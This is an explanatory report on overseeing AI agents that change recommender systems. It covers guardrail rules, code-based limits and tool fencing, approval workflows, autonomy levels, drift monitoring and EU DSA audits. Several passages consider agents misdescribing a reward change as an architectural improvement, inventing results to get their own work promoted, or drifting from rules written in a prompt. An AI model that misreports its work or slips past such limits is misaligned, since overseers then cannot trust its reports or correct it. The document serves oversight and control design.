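People did not control recommenders very carefully even before agents arrived. Wang and colleagues write that YouTube traditionally left its optimizer settings unchanged because tuning them cost too much. At Tencent, an agent compared the weights in a configuration table with the live system's scores. It found one item whose effective weight was 67 times lower than the weight that operators saw and fully controlled.

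Agents can improve oversight as well as strain it. They can check every setting each night and record the reason for every change, which busy engineers often fail to do. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work because there is a limit to how much people can do, but that people still need to check the systems.

Reviewers can also accomplish much more if the company chooses their cases well. In the earlier example, eight of 400 experiments change what the feed rewards. If a software filter flags every change to the reward, the loss or the ranking weights, reviewing those eight takes 12 hours. Reviewers can spend the other 48 hours on a random sample of 32 experiments to check whether the filter misses anything. The filter should examine the code rather than the agent's description, because the agent might describe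 a new loss as a better architecture.

Independent evidence is fairly easy to provide. Reviewers can take metrics from a system the agent cannot alter and look at sample feeds they chose themselves. They can also read the code and write down what they think it does before seeing the agent's explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance.

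Reviewers can refuse a proposal most easily before an experiment begins. The engineers who use Meta's A-MLE can replace the agent's hypothesis before the agent uses any of the computing budget, when nobody has a gain to defend. At launch, a company can make refusal easier by keeping the baseline whenever the reviewer does nothing, and by letting reviewers reject a change without proposing a better one. The reviewers should not have launch targets of their own. These details probably matter, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

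A company can use the method of the emissions experiment to measure how effective its reviewers are. It could plant ten faulty changes a month among the real ones and, if reviewers approve any, withdraw them before they reach users. After a year, it would have 120 results, enough to estimate, to within about nine percentage points, the share of such faults that its reviewers catch.

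## Limits built into the pipeline

Reviewers have less to catch if a component can't take harmful actions. For example, an agent without write access to the ranking weights can't change them, even when its reviewer is tired. Engineers build such limits at many points between an agent's proposal and the recommendations a viewer sees.

### Who does what in AutoLR

NetEase's AutoLR divides the work among language models, ordinary software and people. The language models read papers, propose and criticise changes, and write code. Software that follows fixed steps runs the training jobs, extracts the metrics and determines whether a change becomes the new baseline. Engineers set the objective and the protected metrics, mark the parts of the code that agents may edit, and choose which changes to test on users. A change must pass launch review before it is released to all users.

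*AutoLR* states the first limit as "LLM outputs are proposals, not state transitions." An agent may write that its change improved the score, but the software takes the score from the evaluation itself, so the agent can't promote its own work by inventing a result.

After each training run, the software applies a guardrail rule. For each protected metric *k*, let *m*ₖ be its value, *q*ₖ be +1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better, and *ε*ₖ be the largest loss that engineers allow. A change passes only if, for every protected metric,

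*q*ₖ × (*m*ₖ(changed version) − *m*ₖ(baseline)) ≥ −*ε*ₖ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a video feed protects two metrics. The accuracy of predictions for new users may fall by at most 0.002, and the share of top-ten places that go to reported videos may rise by at most 0.2 percentage points. A change that stays within both limits becomes the baseline (KEEP) if it adds at least 0.001 to the main score. The system saves a change with a smaller gain of at least 0.0005 for later (PACK).

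| Change | Main score | Accuracy for new users | Reported videos in top ten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0040 | −0.0030 | −0.1 points | Discard |
| B | +0.0015 | −0.0010 | +0.1 points | KEEP |
| C | +0.0007 | 0 | 0 | PACK |

Change A has by far the best main score, but the software discards it because it lowers accuracy for new users by 0.0030, more than the limit of 0.0020. Change B shows slightly more reported videos. Lower is better for that metric, so the rule calculates −1 × 0.1 = −0.1, which is above −0.2, and B passes. A system that added the main score to the change in accuracy for new users would have chosen A, with a total of 0.0010 against 0.0005 for B and 0.0007 for C.

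The rule prevents a large gain for most users from offsetting a serious loss to a few, but it also rejects some harmless changes by chance. If a feed has ten protected metrics, and each has an independent 5% chance of crossing its limit through noise alone, the rule will discard about 40% of harmless changes. Kuaishou's AgentX uses looser guardrails partly for this reason.

The surviving guardrail records give some evidence that AutoLR's rule affects decisions, because they show it blocking changes whose main score was good enough. But those records cover only part of one feed and don't show whether the blocked changes would have harmed anyone. The developers also did not compare the system with and without the rule.

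The rule compares each change with the latest baseline, so a protected metric can still decline a little at a time. Engineers could prevent this by also comparing each change with a fixed version from, say, the start of the year. A lucky result can also become the baseline, but because engineers control the live tests, this mostly wastes experiments.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

The 1% limit on one of YouTube's metrics is written in the online agent's prompt, so the language model could break it by mistake. AutoLR's limits are written in code and don't depend on the model following instructions.

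Joshi and colleagues discuss A2AS, a security framework for agents that relies mainly on rules in the model's input. Because the model interprets these rules, variations in its reasoning can lead it to misread them or follow them only in part, a problem A2AS's designers acknowledge and call "security reasoning drift". An agent that makes 100 decisions a week and obeys an instruction 99.5% of the time would disobey it about once every two weeks.

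*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) recommends "tool fencing", which builds limits into the agent's tools. A fenced tool rejects a forbidden request before it has any effect outside the tool, whatever the model intended. One form of fencing restricts the values a tool accepts, and another restricts what the tool can reach. For a video feed, the tool that assigns viewers to experiments might refuse any request for more than 1% of them, and the tool that edits the ranker might have no access to the file containing the reward function.

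A limit in code should also keep working when a company replaces the model. *Who May Release, Who Must Repair* (2026) tested this for software that decides whether a personalised service may release its output. Replacing a fixed set of outputs with a trained recommender changed 787 of 1,008 rankings but none of the permission decisions. This was expected, because the software does not use the recommender's scores to decide, but the test confirmed that the two were separate in practice. Such a limit does not detect a poor model, however. The permission software worked perfectly even though the recommender predicted ratings less accurately than a program that always guessed the average (an error of 1.045 compared with 0.948).

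A bug in code may let every bad change through where a prompt would have stopped most of them, but engineers can test code much more thoroughly than a prompt. The larger drawback of code is that someone has to define the limit exactly. "Don't make the feed worse for small groups of viewers" is a reasonable instruction for a language model, but no tool can enforce it until someone specifies the groups and the measure of "worse". A prompt is therefore a sensible place for considerations that need judgement, while a few lines of code could enforce YouTube's 1% limit because it is already a number.

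### Autonomy at chosen points

Tencent's RecSys Factory lets a language model make only certain decisions within workflows that engineers have set in advance. Ao and colleagues call this "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines". When an operator asks in the company's chat app to repeat yesterday's training, the model selects one of 29 prepared procedures and ordinary code carries it out, so the model can't make up its own sequence of steps. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a similar design built on a finite state machine, a fixed set of stages with permitted moves between them. If the machine has no move from writing code to full launch, an agent can't skip the tests in between.

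Fixed procedures can also include checks that a language model might not run on its own. Before one training job at Tencent, a standard check of nine data tables found three faults. The instructions pointed to the wrong database for one table, a second had weekly records where the job expected daily ones, and a third had no data for January. The job would otherwise have run without an error message and produced a model trained on bad data.

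When training fails, the system stops until an operator responds to the approval card described earlier. The card shows how many times the job has already run, which limits automatic retries. The system also records who approved which fix and when, so the company can trace a later fault to a particular approval. Ao and colleagues reject asking a person only when the model has low confidence, calling it "superficially attractive but wrong for our setting". They want a named person responsible for each fix because every fix changes infrastructure that other teams share.

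Safin and Balta describe a public body that took a different approach from Tencent's. As its system became more accurate, the designers dropped the option of having an expert approve every document before an agent forwarded it to the responsible department, and sent the expert only the uncertain cases. That seems reasonable for internal mail, because the recipient will notice a misdirected letter. Tencent's approach is better suited to changes whose effects are hard to see.

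If two people respond to the same card through different channels, the system logs both responses but does not guarantee their order, so it may be unclear whether an approval or a refusal came last. The record shows what someone approved, but the live system may do something different.

Over 78 days, RecSys Factory made 1,624 calls to command-line tools, and 78.6% succeeded. The success rate is about 84% if correct reports that data had not yet arrived are counted as successes. Database queries succeeded 85.1% of the time and model-training jobs 59.2%. All the calls came from two developers' accounts. The figures measure whether commands ran, but not whether the limits prevented any harm.

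The approval cards did not run during those 78 days. Ao and colleagues tested them in a separate eight-day pilot with two test accounts and 16 runs. Nine runs finished, three stopped at training, three stopped earlier because of data problems, and one was still waiting for an answer to its card when the pilot ended. The pilot shows that the mechanism can work, but provides almost no evidence of how real operators would use it.

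Ao and colleagues also write that four of the safeguards are "team conventions", not hard gates: format checks on requests, isolated tests of code, a threshold for comparing a new version with the baseline, and code review by an engineer at sensitive points. The platform makes these practices easy to follow, but a team under pressure could still skip some of them, and the approval record might not show it.

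The design takes a lot of work, roughly three to six person-months for each new line of business at Tencent. Someone also has to maintain the 29 procedures. The developers recall that the platform cut the initial set-up on two lines from about 14 days to three, but they did not measure the earlier process.

### Several checks in a row

*NOVA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another Tencent system, which redesigns the models behind an advertising service with over a billion users. In each round, agents write four versions of a change. The system first discards versions that need unavailable data or too much computing power. A language model then checks the rest against a list of "semantic rules", which describe how a recommender must work. Four language models rank the versions that pass, and fixed scripts put the top-ranked one through a quick local test and then a full training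 run. The best version from all the rounds can go on to a live test.

The semantic rules target code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. For example, a model might accidentally receive the answer it is supposed to predict, and then look extremely accurate until it is deployed to real users.

Liu and colleagues measured what happened when they removed the rule check on tasks that adapt a design from a research paper:

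| Outcome of a round | All checks | No semantic-rule check |
|---|---|---|
| All four versions broke semantic rules | 13.3% | 24.2% |
| Chosen version failed the local test | 11.7% | 15.2% |
| Full training gave too small a gain | 23.3% | 39.4% |
| Useful gain | 51.7% | 21.2% |

Three engineers judged afterwards which versions had broken the rules, so the first row doesn't depend on the language model's assessment. Each useful gain took about 1.5 full training runs with all the checks and 2.9 without the rules. The percentages could come from as few as 60 rounds for the full system and 33 for the reduced one, but even then a 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The check therefore seems to save training time overall, though the study doesn't count the cost of running the language models.

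The rules can miss errors. In one task, the model predicted three kinds of conversion, such as a purchase after seeing an advertisement. In the third round, an agent added a training signal meant for the first kind but connected it to the predictions and outcomes for another kind. The change passed the rules and the local test. The system found the mistake only because predictions for the first kind barely improved and those for the third got worse, which prompted an inspection of the code. It then added a rule against this error for later rounds. If the wrong signal had happened to raise the scores, the code might not have been inspected.

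The pipeline enforced its final checks in both published cases. One design improved accuracy by at most 0.05 points, short of the 0.15 threshold, and did not go to a live test. Another reached 0.15 and was tested live on 5% of traffic for six days, where it raised the value of sales by 1.25% to 2.02% across the three kinds of conversion.

*AutoLR* describes PILOT, a system in which fixed services make the statistical decisions, check permissions and save changes to an experiment's status. Because the agent doesn't control the statistics, it can't try several tests and report the one that favours its idea. *PEAR* (2026) moves search strategies through successive levels of evaluation, ending with a live test strong enough to support a launch decision. Two such tests showed gains of 2.7% and 3.3% in orders per daily user. These results show that the strategies worked, but not how much the successive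 levels of evaluation contributed.

### Switches, staged rollout and rollback

Engineers can add a switch, off by default, that keeps a change from reaching viewers after it passes the last offline check. *AgentX* requires every new ranking strategy to leave the existing score unchanged until someone turns on that strategy's own switch. For example, if an agent adds code that multiplies the score of live broadcasts by 1.2, the code can be deployed without affecting the ranking. Without the switch, the new score could reach viewers with the next software update, before anyone has reviewed it.

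A switch is easy to add, but old switches accumulate, and inactive code can hide a mistake. The AgentX developers describe strategies that agents wrote correctly but never connected to the ranking pipeline. A live test of such a strategy would compare the current feed with itself, and the company might conclude that a good idea had no effect. *AutoLR* requires evidence that the new mechanism is active, which should catch this error.

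The only settings AgentX can change are those on an approved list. Each change goes to a small share of traffic first, and the system waits a minimum period before extending it. If monitoring finds instability, the rollout stops. Kuaishou has about 400 million users, so a fault caught while 1% of them have the change affects about 4 million people.

A staged rollout protects well against crashes and sudden failures but much less against slow harm, because a short trial on a small share of traffic won't reveal an effect on satisfaction that an ordinary A/B test can't detect. *AgentX* gives no figures for how often a staged rollout stopped a bad change.

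In Pan and colleagues' RecEvolve, software works directly in the production version-control system and rolls back any change that fails the offline rule, restoring the earlier version of the code. It did not roll back the change to a smaller batch, which had made the test easier, because that change passed.

A company can also roll back a model for only some users. At one Tencent business, an analysis found nine groups of customers for whom the trained model would probably earn less than the old written rules. Operators returned those groups to the rules and kept the model for the rest. This option is useful, but it requires the company to maintain the old system.

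Rolling back a bad version doesn't undo everything that happened while it was running. In the experiment on X described earlier, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to after the researchers switched it off. Viewers' reactions to the bad version also stay in the logs, and the next model will train on them unless engineers have marked which version produced each record.

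Safin and Balta also argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who approved it. They recommend "write staging", in which an agent saves a draft and a separate step makes it official. For a feed, the agent could write new weights to a pending file that has no effect until an engineer activates it. A mistaken draft is then easy to discard, but once the weights go live, the engineer's approval doesn't make their effects on viewers any easier to reverse.

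### Permissions and duties that software can enforce

As a feed acquires more agents and tools, separate limits in each tool become hard to track. Joshi and colleagues propose writing all the rules in one place, in a formal language. Their prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each action and reduces it to who is acting, what they are doing and what the action affects. A policy engine outside the language model then permits or refuses the action. AgenticRei refuses any action that no rule permits, and also refuses if the engine fails.

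The language can express more than permission and refusal. These rules for a video feed are invented:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may change the ranker's architecture |
| Prohibition | The agent may not change the ranking criterion |
| Priority | Signed approval from the head of ranking overrides that prohibition |
| Duty | After changing the criterion, the agent must notify the child-safety team within an hour |
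| Waiver | The agent need not notify anyone if it only restored an earlier version |

Rules can also apply to whole categories. The company could define "ranking criterion" to include the reward function, the score weights, the loss and the weighting of training examples. RecEvolve's switch to weighting examples by the square root of watch time would then need approval, even if the agent presented it as an architectural improvement. But the software has to detect such changes, and writing code to do that may be harder than writing the policy. If the agent makes the change in one line of a model file, and the software records it only as "edit model file", the software won't apply the rule.

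The prototype took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, which is trivial for an agent that waits hours for a training job. Writing the rules takes more effort because it requires people who understand both the organisation's policies and formal logic. AgenticRei does not yet check rules for conflicts in advance.

The evidence is limited to the prototype, which simulates the check on signed approvals and which Joshi and colleagues have not yet connected to the production systems that run agents. The prototype can require an agent to accept a duty before it gets permission, but can't make the agent carry out the duty. If the deadline passes, it raises an alarm, which helps only if someone responds. Its log records the rule and policy version behind each decision, so an investigator could later see which rules were in force, but the log can't be used to prove that nobody has altered it.

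### How much autonomy to allow

These mechanisms don't determine how much autonomy an agent should have. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil decides this. Assessors first rate the system's capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest level of autonomy they will consider, from A1 to A5. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move down one level at a time until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the system before using it.

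The last column applies the levels to a feed and is illustrative:

| Level | The person's role | What an agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Starts each task | Calculate a metric on request |
| A2, "instructions on" | Decides, using the agent's advice | Suggest new score weights |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises and can reverse actions | Run a live test that an engineer approved |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and constraints | Choose and run its own live tests |
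| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Launch changes for everyone |

One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another ExxonMobil system helps engineers interpret some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice (A2), because a wrong decision about underground equipment can be dangerous and largely irreversible.

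The main benefit of rating capability separately from permission is that a better language model doesn't automatically get more authority. If a company upgrades the model behind its feed agent, the assessors may raise the agent's capability rating without changing its permissions. NOVA similarly separates the difficulty of a task, which has four levels, from the setting that determines whether the system runs alone or waits for a person to confirm the plan and code.

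Limits built into the pipeline can also keep a capable system from doing useful work. Zheng and colleagues report no measured outcomes, so it isn't clear whether the lower levels prevented accidents or only slowed people down. Safin and Balta have not tested their framework empirically either.

A single autonomy level is probably too coarse for a whole recommender system. AutoLR's agents, for example, have considerable freedom in offline experiments, but for live tests they can only prepare candidates for engineers to choose from. A company could set a level for each kind of action, with the lowest levels for changes to the ranking criterion.

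### A bad objective can pass every check

Suppose a company wants people to watch more minutes of video and protects three metrics: crashes, reported videos and advertising revenue. An agent proposes a ranking bonus for videos that keep people watching after midnight. The code breaks no rule and the offline score rises. The bonus stays switched off until an authorised engineer approves a test, and the staged rollout finds no faults. In the live test, viewing rises by 0.3% and the protected metrics hold steady, so launch review approves the change. Every limit has worked as designed, but some viewers sleep less, which none of the protected metrics measures.

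A guardrail on late-night viewing would stop this change, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Metrics that measure something different from the main objective offer broader protection. *AutoLR* reports three live metrics: the share of users who consume content, the time they spend on it and the number of items they view. All three could rise if the feed became harder to stop using. NOVA's live test measured the value of sales and the accuracy of predicted conversions, neither of which shows whether people were glad they had bought the products. Satisfaction scores from viewer surveys would be a better guardrail because they could fall while viewing time rises. Surveys are slow and noisy, though, so the company would need larger tests or wider margins.

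AutoLR does not let agents change the objective. This stops them from choosing an easier target, but it also stops them from correcting a bad objective. At YouTube, agents can rewrite the reward function, so they could in principle correct a bad reward or make it worse.

A company could instead let agents advise on the objective but not change it, which is level A2 in ExxonMobil's scheme. An agent might search the logs for groups of viewers who watch more but rate what they watch lower, and report these groups to the people who set the weights. Those people would have to take the reports seriously even when the main metric was rising.

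## Monitoring after launch and scrutiny from outside

Harms that checks before launch miss, such as lost sleep, may still show up afterwards if someone measures them. Companies have by far the best data for this, because they record what they recommend and how people respond. Outsiders have much less data, but they can investigate questions that a company would rather avoid.

### Drift

A ranker can get worse through drift even if nobody changes it. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in what the model does with that data. New slang, a school holiday or a broken data table may cause it.

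Ao and colleagues traced one such problem at Tencent to a table that should have had one row for each region and mobile carrier but had several, so training examples that drew on it appeared two or three times. Training still ran without errors, and the duplicates had already distorted the data for the previous round of modelling. After the repair, the system counted 6,943 conversions and the business team counted 6,961. A count from another team is a good check because the same fault is unlikely to affect both counts.

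Engineers can also track what the recommender shows. A common measure is the population stability index, which adds up over all categories

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, an index value below 0.1 counts as stable. Suppose sleep sounds fall from 2% of recommendations to 0.5%, and everything else rises from 98% to 99.5%. The index is only 0.021, so no alarm goes off even though sleep sounds have lost three quarters of their exposure. Small categories need their own limits, set relative to their usual size.

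### When the average improves and a small group loses

In this hypothetical test, a million viewers get recommendations based on a new reward function that favours active viewing. One in fifty regularly plays sleep sounds, and these viewers start with the same average satisfaction score as the rest.

| Group | Viewers | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| People who play sleep sounds | 20,000 | −10% |
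| Everyone else | 980,000 | +0.5% |
| All viewers | 1,000,000 | +0.29% |

The overall change is 0.98 × 0.5% − 0.02 × 10% = 0.29%. If its standard error is 0.05 points, the gain is nearly six standard errors above zero, and reviewers have no statistical reason to delay the launch. For a group one fiftieth the size, the standard error is about seven times as large (√50), or 0.35 points. The company therefore has enough data to clearly detect a 10% loss in that group, but nobody has defined the group.

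Checking every conceivable group produces false alarms. Among 1,000 groups that a change doesn't affect, about 50 will appear to gain or lose under the usual 5% standard. A Bonferroni correction removes nearly all of these false alarms by requiring a difference of about four standard errors, but then a real loss of 1% among people who play sleep sounds would usually go unnoticed. A sensible compromise is to name the most important groups in advance and treat an apparent loss in any other group as a reason to run a second test. Engineers should also define groups by what people did before the test. Otherwise, someone who stops playing sleep sounds because of the change drops out of the group it harmed.

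Real results can be just as uneven. Among one carrier's customers, Tencent's new model raised revenue per thousand impressions by 10% to 31% in four regions and changed it by less than 1% in three. For a second carrier, operators returned nine groups to the old rules after an analysis predicted gains of 14% to 45% from doing so. Ao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for individual groups, so some of this variation may be noise.

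### Holdouts, complaints and alarms

A long-term holdout is a small random group of users who keep the old system for months while everyone else receives each new change. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of many launches, which separate tests can't do. In the earlier example of an audio app, a holdout would show how much podcast listening had fallen in total. It could also show whether Kuaishou's eight successful changes add up to 0.561% more time in the app.

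Holdouts are harder to interpret the longer they last. If engineers freeze the old ranker in January, by December it has little information about new creators, and part of the difference between the two groups comes from the old ranker being out of date. If they keep retraining it, most of the new data comes from people who use the new feed. Creators also adapt their videos to the ranker that most people have. Even so, a holdout is probably the best evidence a company can get about slow effects, such as whether people eventually leave.

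Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but only if people know how to complain and someone acts on what they report. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of audit reports, the highest share for any duty it examined. A low complaint rate may therefore mean that people have given up on complaining.

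The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a platform overturns, has a similar weakness. If a platform removes 10,000 videos, 200 people appeal and 80 win, it has reversed 40% of the appealed decisions but only 0.8% of all removals. The true error rate could be well above 0.8%, because many people don't bother to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of the other 9,800 removals would give a much better estimate.

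An alarm can stop an experiment as soon as a metric falls too far. Frequent checks catch harm sooner but also produce more false alarms. If software checks a change that has no effect ten times at equal intervals, using a 5% significance threshold each time, it will raise a false alarm at some point in about 19% of tests. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. A company can reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than false findings of success, since stopping a good change by mistake only delays it. The alarm should run in software that the agent can't edit, and engineers can check that it works by adding a fault to a small test.

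### The weight that was not in force

All this monitoring depends on the company knowing what its system is doing. At Tencent, up to 46 items compete for up to four slots on a page customers see after paying a telecom bill. Business staff adjust a weight for each item, and the logs contain about 920 changes in 30 days. Before changing a weight, staff can ask a language-model assistant what effect the change would have.

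The weight in the settings table was not always the one that determined the ranking. Ao and colleagues describe how the assistant worked out the effective weight from the daily records, which contain both the model's predicted probability of a click and the item's score. If

score = weight × predicted probability

then dividing the score by the prediction gives the weight. For example, suppose the settings table shows a weight of 0.67 for an item with a predicted probability of 4%. Its score should be 0.0268. If the recorded score is 0.0004, the effective weight is 0.0004 / 0.04 = 0.01, which is 67 times lower. The figures in this example are invented, but 67 is the actual ratio that the assistant found for one item. A separate system that enforces quotas and rate limits had changed the weight after the operators set it.

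This method works only if the formula is right. If the score also included the item's price, the ratio would combine price and weight. An engineer can test the formula by repeating the division for many customers, because a fixed weight should come out the same whatever the predicted probability.

The settings table reliably recorded what the operators had asked for, but not what the system did. An operator who raised such a weight from 0.45 to 0.80 could have approved a change that customers barely noticed, and an auditor who relied on the table would have described a ranking that nobody saw. The assistant's analysis also found seven items that customers almost never saw, although their configured weights should apparently have put them first in 38.3% of cases. Tencent's assistant now shows the configured and effective weights side by side. The same caution applies to X's published code.

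### What outsiders can observe

Researchers once collected posts in bulk through tools that the platforms provided. X withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). Researchers now rely more on methods that need less cooperation from platforms.

**Test accounts** simulate users. A researcher might create 20 new accounts with the same stated age and location, have ten watch every sad video to the end and ten skip them all, and compare the feeds after a week. If sad videos make up 40% of the first group's feeds and 5% of the second's, the system has responded to the viewing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for official audits. It also cites research in which small choices, such as session length, changed the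 conclusions.

A single pair of accounts isn't enough, partly because platforms experiment on test accounts too. If a platform runs 100 independent experiments on 1% of accounts each, a given account has a 63% chance of being in at least one. Two identical accounts may therefore get different feeds for reasons unrelated to what they watched.

Test accounts can also check whether a platform's explanations for its recommendations are accurate. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who accepted such explanations would be relying on an unreliable account of how the system works.

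Donated data comes from real users who download their viewing history or install software that records their feed. It shows what those users saw, which a simulation can't guarantee. But volunteers may not be typical users, and a history full of sad videos could result from the viewer's own searches as much as from the ranker.

Browser experiments, such as the one that moved hostile political posts up or down on X, are good evidence of how the order of posts affects people because they assign that order randomly. But they can't easily reach feeds inside phone apps.

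### What the published audits concluded

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. Audits could reveal things that test accounts can't, because auditors can see internal documents and question staff. They also address a long-standing complaint, discussed in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), that nobody verifies the figures platforms publish about themselves.

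Two of the duties that auditors test deal specifically with recommenders. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Article 38 requires at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. In the first round of audits, 13% to 25% of opinions on these duties were negative, depending on the duty. KPMG, itself an audit firm, found no negative opinions on either duty in the second round, which covered 23 services. On the duty to explain the main parameters, 30% of opinions were positive with comments. Many platforms still gave too little detail about how much each parameter counts.

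Both articles are about explanations and settings. A platform could accurately describe a ranker that leads teenagers from one sad video to the next and still comply with both.

Articles 34 and 35 address effects on users more directly, because they require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and elections. In the first round of audits, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Only X received any negative opinions on these articles. Auditors declined to give an opinion on four services that the European Commission was already investigating. KPMG reports that in the second round, investigations again prevented auditors from reaching conclusions about several social media platforms.

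Auditors also treated similar situations differently. They gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of the number of open investigations. They gave X a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although every opinion on its individual duties was positive or positive with comments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that, without clear standards, the effectiveness of recommender audits depends on which firm conducts them.

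Solarova and colleagues attribute part of the problem to methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure. These methods work well for an approval process that stays the same from month to month, but less well for a ranker that responds differently to each person. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes auditors as reluctant to assess systemic risks, especially those involving recommenders. However, KPMG found that when auditors assessed recommenders, they always did some direct testing rather than relying only on companies' internal controls.

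Platforms' own risk reports give auditors little to test because they lack baselines, amplification rates (how much extra exposure the recommender gives something) and comparisons with what would have happened under a different design. Liberties and EPD, two campaign groups, call recommenders the "least assessable" structural part of the risks these reports cover.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed breaches the DSA because it can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding concerns Articles 34 and 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It doesn't contradict the lack of negative opinions on Articles 27 and 38, but it shows that opinions on those articles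 establish little about a feed's effects.

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that platforms had not yet published all of the third round's reports by 1 December 2026. They note that these reports still don't address whether companies keep users safe. But an auditor can reject a client's reasoning, as FTI Consulting did when it dismissed Pornhub's argument against site-wide age checks and rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

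### Access to data since October 2025

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains two ways researchers can get platforms' data under Article 40. They can apply directly to a platform for public data. For other data, they need approval from a national regulator, which for most large platforms is Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must meet seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a request no larger than the research needs. Once a regulator has approved them, platforms are legally required to comply, according to the European Commission.

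The second route could be more valuable. Germany's Weizenbaum Institute says this route covers personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests. These results could show what a change did and what the company had learned about it.

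Data access for vetted researchers under the DSA has so far produced very little. Before it opened, 103 of 116 researchers who answered an Irish survey planned to apply within a year, and they expected to submit 602 applications (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*). By May 2026, about seven months after the opening, researchers had filed almost 50 applications, and none had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). The Commission and national regulators met platforms that month to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns's notes from a conference talk stated that regulators had still not approved any applications.

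One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed five of the seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The team had not proved its researcher status, for example, or given enough detail about its commercial independence and security. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience does not obviously explain the result.

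Strict vetting makes sense because a recommendation history can reveal someone's illness or politics. But researchers also have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission does not require these to be exhaustive, and Bruns's notes describe the existing ones as superficial. An applicant may not know whether a platform records the reason for each recommendation, let alone what it calls the field that holds it.

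Access to public data varies by platform. According to Bruns, X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Audits have provided little information about access to non-public data. KPMG found no negative opinions on Article 40 in the second round of audits, but those audits covered a period before the new procedure began. Platforms had written procedures during that period but had received no requests to test them on.

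### Pattern, cause and knowledge

Suppose researchers suspect that a video feed gives unhappy teenagers a growing number of sad videos. They would need different evidence to show that the pattern exists, that the recommender causes it, and that the company knew about it.

| Method | The pattern exists | The recommender caused it | The company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | For simulated behaviour | Yes, if accounts differ only in what they watch | No |
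| Donated data | For the people who donate | Not without a comparison group | No |
| Browser experiment | For volunteers | Shows the effect of an order, not why the ranker chose it | No |
| Published code | No | Suggests a mechanism | Shows a choice, not awareness of its effects |
| Article 37 audit | If the auditor tests outputs | Possible, but rarely attempted | Possible, through documents and interviews |
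| Article 40 non-public data | Yes | Yes, if it includes A/B tests | Yes, if it includes internal documents |

The methods work best together. Donated histories could show that the pattern affects real teenagers, and test accounts could show that watching sad videos is enough to produce it. Neither would identify which part of the pipeline is responsible. As with X's feed, only the company can test that directly.

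A company's knowledge of harm is the hardest thing to prove from outside. The best-known evidence has come from leaks, such as the internal documents on Meta's recommender that Frances Haugen, a former employee, released in 2021. Agents could make such evidence more common but harder to interpret. An agent's experiment log might show clear harm to teenagers, but no employee may have read it. The company would have had the information, but whether that counts as knowing about the harm is a legal question.

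### Auditing a system that keeps changing

X (2025) published an audit that covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. X released the code for its rebuilt ranking system in January 2026, so the audit's conclusions may not apply to the new ranker. A delay of about five months between the end of the audit period and publication is normal, since second-round reports appeared in late November and early December 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. At Google's 2023 rate of search changes, about 2,000 changes would go live in that time.

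Most changes are small, and an audit of a company's procedures may remain valid through thousands of them, but findings about the system's behaviour go out of date sooner. If test accounts receive few sad videos on 3 March and an agent's new reward function goes live on 7 March, the earlier result is no longer evidence about the current feed. When a platform runs about 100 experiments a week, as YouTube does, users also get different versions of the feed at the same time, and an auditor may not know which version a test account received.

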